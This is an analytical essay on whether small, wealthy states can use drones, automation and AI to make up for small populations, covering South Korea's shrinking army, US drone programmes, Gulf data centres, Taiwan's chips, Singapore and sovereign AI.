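South Korea has about twice as many people as North Korea, but a much smaller army and few young men to fill it. Its armed forces aim for 500,000 troops. In 2023 a government defence institute expected them to shrink to about 450,000 by 2033, but they reached that level within two years (Yi, 2026, *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military*). On present trends they will fall below 400,000 in 2038. The number of 20-year-old men will drop from 257,000 in 2022 to 120,000 by 2043, and this prospect has revived the debate over drafting women (Park, 2026, *Should women serve?*).

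The government wants machines to do more of the work. It plans to have at least 20,000 cheap drones by 2030, and about thirty times as many drones of all kinds by 2040 as it has now, according to a Korean-language report by 송 (2026), *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*. The defence minister aims to cut the force guarding the land border from about 22,000 soldiers to 6,000 by around 2040. AI would detect unusual movements and mobile troops would respond, so soldiers would no longer have to watch the whole fence.

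That would free 16,000 soldiers, but the target depends on trials at each stage. Horowitz mentioned in 2018 that South Korea had developed a semi-autonomous sentry weapon for the border, yet thousands of soldiers still stand guard there. No published figure shows that unmanned systems have replaced a comparable number of troops. The army is shrinking mainly because of low birth rates, and automation is lagging behind.

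Even the plan for 2040 relies heavily on people. It reduces total defence personnel, including civilians and some reservists, only from about 560,000 to 500,000. Career soldiers would rise from 40% to 63% of the active force, partly to operate and maintain the new equipment, and Yi reports doubts that enough will volunteer. The ministry is also looking for conscripts among men it used to excuse from active service. The Korea Daily's *mental health military exemption* (2026) reports that from January 2027, a man with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder will need a year of treatment to avoid active service, whereas six months used to be enough for a civilian posting.

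### The United States against Chinese mass

The United States also wants machines to offset China's larger military. China has about two million people in active military service, compared with 1.3 million in the United States. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a program to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems by August 2025. It planned to spend $1 billion on the program over the first two years (Robertson, 2024, *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator*). According to press reports at the deadline, only hundreds had been delivered.

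Its main successor, the Drone Dominance Program, aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports rapid technical progress. In the first trials, only 24% of drones reached 10 kilometres. In the second, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. The Pentagon then planned to buy about 60,000 more drones.

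Production has been slower. By late August 2026, companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the programme's public tracker, although the last were due weeks earlier. Ukraine builds that many in less than a day. Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts, because American law bars the military from using Chinese ones. Metz told Reuters that most drones in the programme's first phase probably had Chinese motors anyway. In Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026), he acknowledges that American output remains a fraction of Ukraine's.

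The Pentagon has delivered more elsewhere, though mostly for defence. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that American forces in the Middle East received over 24,000 counter-drone systems this year, but only about 1,300 long-range attack drones. Combat there has also strengthened the case for quantity. DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) reports that the US Air Force wants a cheaper successor in large numbers after losing dozens of Reapers, its large armed drones, in the war with Iran.

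This excludes China's own arsenal, but China supplies components for millions of Ukrainian and Russian drones and could presumably build at least as many for itself. Wealth alone has not given the United States a comparable number of drones. A small, rich state with little manufacturing would face the same problem and have fewer ways to solve it.

### Cheap weapons and long wars

Some scholars nevertheless expect cheap, precise weapons to help smaller states. T. X. Hammes, a retired American marine colonel, argued in *Technology Converges; Power Diffuses* (2016) that small, smart weapons would give minor powers abilities that only great powers once had. Ukraine's war at sea supports his argument. Ukraine had hardly any navy, but it used missiles and sea drones to drive Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. It only needed to make those waters too dangerous for Russian ships, not to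 control them.

Stephen Biddle, an American scholar of warfare, doubts that new weapons have transformed war on land. In *Back in the Trenches* (2023), he argues that the fighting in Ukraine resembles earlier wars because armies adapt to new weapons by dispersing, digging in and keeping reserves behind the front. Those methods require soldiers to replace the dead and exhausted, and territory for defenders to fall back into. They also give both sides time to expand production. Ukraine's infantry shortage and Israel's growing army fit Biddle's account better than Hammes's.

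Lack of territory is a particular problem for very small states. Ukraine has lost ground and kept fighting, but Singapore is less than 30 kilometres from north to south. Attack drones with a range of 15 kilometres, like those in the American trials, could reach much of it from outside its borders.

Such a state would do best to make an invasion fail quickly, and it could buy many of the weapons in advance. The American programme costs at least $5,500 per drone. At that price, the 3 million drones Ukraine makes in six months would cost about $16.5 billion, or 2.5% of Singapore's yearly output. A rich city-state could afford that. But drones become outdated as enemies learn to jam them. And if the invader kept fighting after the stockpile ran out, the defender would need factories or foreign suppliers to replenish it.

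## Who controls the chips, energy and factories

A state that wants machines to do the work of people needs chips, data centres, electricity, AI models, robots and factories. The United States and China hold much of the world's supply of most of these.

| Share of world total | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute | about 75% | about 15% | about 10% |
| Electricity generation | about 14% | about 32% | about 54% |
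| Manufacturing output | about 17% | about 28% | about 55% |

The compute figures are a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, from a sample of large AI computing clusters. The other figures are rounded and date from 2023 and 2024. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) also puts the combined American and Chinese share of compute at about 90%, and reports that the fifty top-ranked AI models all come from these two countries. The United States leads in compute, but China generates more than twice as much electricity and manufactures far more, and these matter more than compute for building robots and power stations.

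Small rich states have a lot of money per citizen, but the largest American firms can outspend them. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion this year, more than the yearly output of either Singapore or the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Norway's state fund, the world's largest at roughly $2 trillion, could match that spending for less than three years, even if it sold everything it owns.

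A small state can still afford some large data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, or about 6% of Singapore's annual GDP. Electricity is a tighter limit there, because running the centre around the clock would take about 15% of what Singapore generates. The UAE has more energy to spare, but its planned five-gigawatt campus would need about a quarter of the electricity the country now generates.

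### From compute to power

It is still unclear how much a state loses by having less compute. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask how differences in countries' computing capacity become differences in national power. For example, they ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's compute would make scientific discoveries decisively faster.

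Suppose useful results grow in proportion to C^b, where C is compute and b measures how strongly results depend on it. Ten times the compute gives ten times the results if b is 1, but only about twice the results if b is 0.3, in which case a small state with good scientists might make up the difference. Nobody has measured b for science or military planning, and it may not be constant.

Pruet and colleagues distinguish between AI that improves gradually with more resources and AI whose abilities jump at certain thresholds. Such jumps could occur in military planning, where a move that looks attractive, such as reorganising an army's supplies, may prove to be a mistake only many decisions later. A side whose AI can plan that far ahead can set a trap that its opponent's AI cannot detect, so even a modest lead could matter. If the important thresholds require far more compute than anyone has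 used so far, only the United States and perhaps China will reach them. A rival that expects to fall behind abruptly also has more reason to attack the leader's data centres.

The paper proposes tracking National Inference Compute, the sustained rate at which a country can deliver AI output of a given quality. Inference means running a model rather than training it. This measure is more informative than a chip count because idle chips produce no output and a better model produces more on the same hardware. A companion measure, Compute Mobilization Latency, is the time a government would need to redirect the country's compute to a national purpose.

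That delay could be long in a small country whose data centres mostly serve foreign companies. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, therefore propose measuring the share of its compute that a country controls. They compare a state that relies on foreign AI infrastructure to an air force flying from another country's airfields. By their measure, a state that hosts a gigawatt of compute but controls only 200 megawatts scores 20%.

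### The Gulf's bid

The Gulf monarchies are the best test of whether states can become AI powers through money and energy. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the UAE has invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. Its largest project is the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes as the largest of its kind outside the United States.

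G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, leads the project. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first part, a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned campus, were due to start up this year.

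Some Emirati compute is already running elsewhere, including the installation described in CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). By comparison, the American company SpaceXAI has about 550,000 chips in a single complex.

Saudi Arabia's programme is at an earlier stage. Its main AI company, Humain, belongs to the state's investment fund and plans more than six gigawatts of capacity. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At $40 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for about 1% of the planned capacity.

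The UAE and Saudi Arabia need American permission to buy the chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres.

In July 2026 Washington eased its rules on exporting AI chips to the UAE. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that the Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies in the country no longer need licences for the chips. The exemption covers the armed forces but, according to the law firm Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), not state-owned corporations. The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless Washington renews it, according to *Department of Commerce Upgrades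 the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, by the law firm Steptoe.

War has also shown that data centres in the Gulf are vulnerable to attack. In March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. Reuters' sources confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

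The UAE is now likely to spread most of the campus across several sites. Officials are considering air defences and underground halls, and may put the most sensitive computers inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Spreading out the data centres would make them harder to destroy, but a small country has fewer places to put them, and the extra protection costs money.

### Should Washington help?

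The American case for hosting compute in the Gulf rests on capital, energy and political alignment. The UAE can pay for data centres and power them, while opposition to new data centres is growing in the United States. The Commerce Department also cites the UAE's investments in America, which it values at more than $1 trillion. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, gives the UAE's help in the war with Iran as another reason. Supplying the UAE with chips ties it to Washington and gives it a reason to avoid Chinese technology.

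Critics worry that the technology will leak to China through smuggled chips or Chinese companies renting compute remotely. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants the commerce secretary to testify about the security risks. The export rule promises favourable review of chip applications involving MGX, a state-backed fund that made a $2 billion investment using a cryptocurrency linked to the president's family.

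Washington could also lose leverage, since it cannot easily take back chips once they are in Abu Dhabi. But AI chips lose value quickly, and Washington can refuse to supply the next generation. The data centres' exposure to attack is a harder problem, because in a war the United States might have to defend them or lose compute it was counting on.

The arrangement gives the UAE income, access to good models and a stronger claim on American protection, but little independence. Although the country can use American chips to become more productive, or even to strengthen its armed forces, it would struggle to use them in ways that Washington opposed.

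### Taiwan's chokepoint

Taiwan, with 23 million people, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in TSMC's factories. This production is a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control and that others cannot quickly replace, even with plenty of money.

The journalist Craig Addison argued in *Silicon Shield* (2001) that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from China. An invasion would cut off supplies that China needs and give the United States a strong reason to intervene. The argument has become stronger in one respect, because the American AI industry now depends on Taiwanese factories.

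American export controls already deny China many of the best chips that Taiwan makes, and China is building its own chip industry, so it has less to lose by disrupting Taiwan's production. A government that cares enough about taking Taiwan may also accept a severe economic loss.

Taiwan's chip industry may give the United States less reason to defend the island as production moves abroad. TSMC has committed $165 billion to factories and research in Arizona, and some Taiwanese fear that American support will weaken once the United States can make the chips at home. Others reply that the newest processes and most of the engineers remain in Taiwan, and that new factories take years to build. The shield will therefore probably weaken slowly. It is hard to establish whether it has ever deterred an attack, because the difficulty of crossing the strait and the prospect of American intervention would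 discourage China anyway.

Even if a chokepoint stays intact, it can make a small state valuable to a great power without leaving that state free to use it as it likes. Taiwan could hardly withhold chips from the United States without harming the country that protects it. It also imports nearly all its energy, so a blockade could stop its chip factories without damaging them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, but the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019 under American pressure.

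### Singapore as a hub

Singapore controls no comparable chokepoint and has too little land and electricity to copy the Gulf. In 2024 it announced at least 300 megawatts of additional data-centre capacity, about 6% of the capacity planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. It has concentrated instead on using AI well. Its 2023 national strategy set a target of 15,000 AI specialists, and a government-backed programme adapts foreign models to Southeast Asian languages.

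This is a sensible way to become more productive, and it depends more on skilled people and companies that adopt AI quickly than on owning the most chips. But Singapore also earns money as a place where foreign companies do business, and it can play that role only with the great powers' consent.

In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for AI chips going to Singapore and four other countries, over concern that some chips were ending up in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American firm can therefore put chips in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean firm can.

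The same rule restricts data centres anywhere in the world that sell large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The licence requirement starts at a total processing performance of 12 million on the American government's scale, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A hub that relies on American chips can no longer freely serve both American and Chinese customers. Washington eased its rules for the UAE and tightened them for Singapore within five months, so neither wealth nor competence guarantees a small state's supply of chips.

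### Running a model and training one

Governments often call the answer to this dependence sovereign AI, meaning AI under national control. Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish control over running models from the ability to train the best ones. Installing an existing model on a country's own computers for government and essential services costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapting a model to a national language costs a few million. Many countries can afford both, and much routine work does not need the best model.

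Training at the frontier is much harder. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 to 5 billion, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect the largest single training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. That is out of reach for a poor country but less than 1% of Singapore's yearly output, so a rich small state has more trouble getting chips and experienced researchers than paying for one training run. Staying at the frontier could cost far more. If the cost of a $1 billion run grew 2.4 times each year, the average rate since 2016, it would reach about $33 billion after four years.

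About 70% of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one, according to an index from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. A country that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies may still use American chips.

A small state may also depend on American models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, even one living in the United States, access to its Fable and Mythos models. The reported reason was that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

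Businesses and governments in allied countries went without a tool they relied on until international access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards. In the meantime, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Customers who used the models through the large cloud companies lost access too. Owning a data centre would not have helped, because Anthropic does not give customers copies of its models to run themselves.

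The United States has commercial reasons to use this power sparingly, since American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite navigation, where Europe spent heavily on its own system even though the United States had never denied its allies GPS. Few small states could pay for their own equivalent in AI, although they could share one.

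### Cheaper models, expensive factories

Open-weight models offer a cheaper defence. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough chips can keep and run a copy that no government can switch off remotely. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which narrowed the gap with the best closed models. But in a British and American test of hacking ability, it broke through a simulated company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

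These models carry political risks too. China could stop its companies from publishing future models, and in July the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights while they can and keep enough compute to run them.

Better algorithms also lower the cost of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credits better algorithms with many of the recent gains in capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If a chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, Abu Dhabi's installation of 16,000 chips could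 complete 10^26 operations in about ten weeks. By that measure, a small, rich state already has enough hardware for a serious attempt at training a frontier model.

The calculation leaves out the experiments researchers use to decide what to train, and a state would also have to discover or obtain Anthropic's methods. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that "most" models may not include the largest. Algorithmic progress can also favour states with more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. In his invented example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient.

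Cheaper training therefore makes good models easier to build, but the best models are still hard to build. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks progress may speed up further as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs do not grow much. The leaders would benefit first because they have the most compute for running AI researchers.

Physical production is harder to expand than AI software, because a country can copy a model in hours but must build each power station and factory. In the earlier estimates for replacing 45 million workers, computing made up only about 2% of the combined cost of robots, computing, factories and equipment, so even free models and chips would leave about 98% of the cost. More efficient algorithms would save some electricity in data centres, but a country would still need power for its steelworks.

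A small state could import the robots and machine tools instead, but that also requires foreign consent. China makes about 90% of the strong permanent magnets that robot motors commonly use, and it restricted their export in 2025. Japan, Germany and South Korea can supply many of the machines, so a buyer has more choice than with advanced chips. But a small state would have to compete for them with the United States and China, which have larger economies and could be trying to expand their own industries at the same time.
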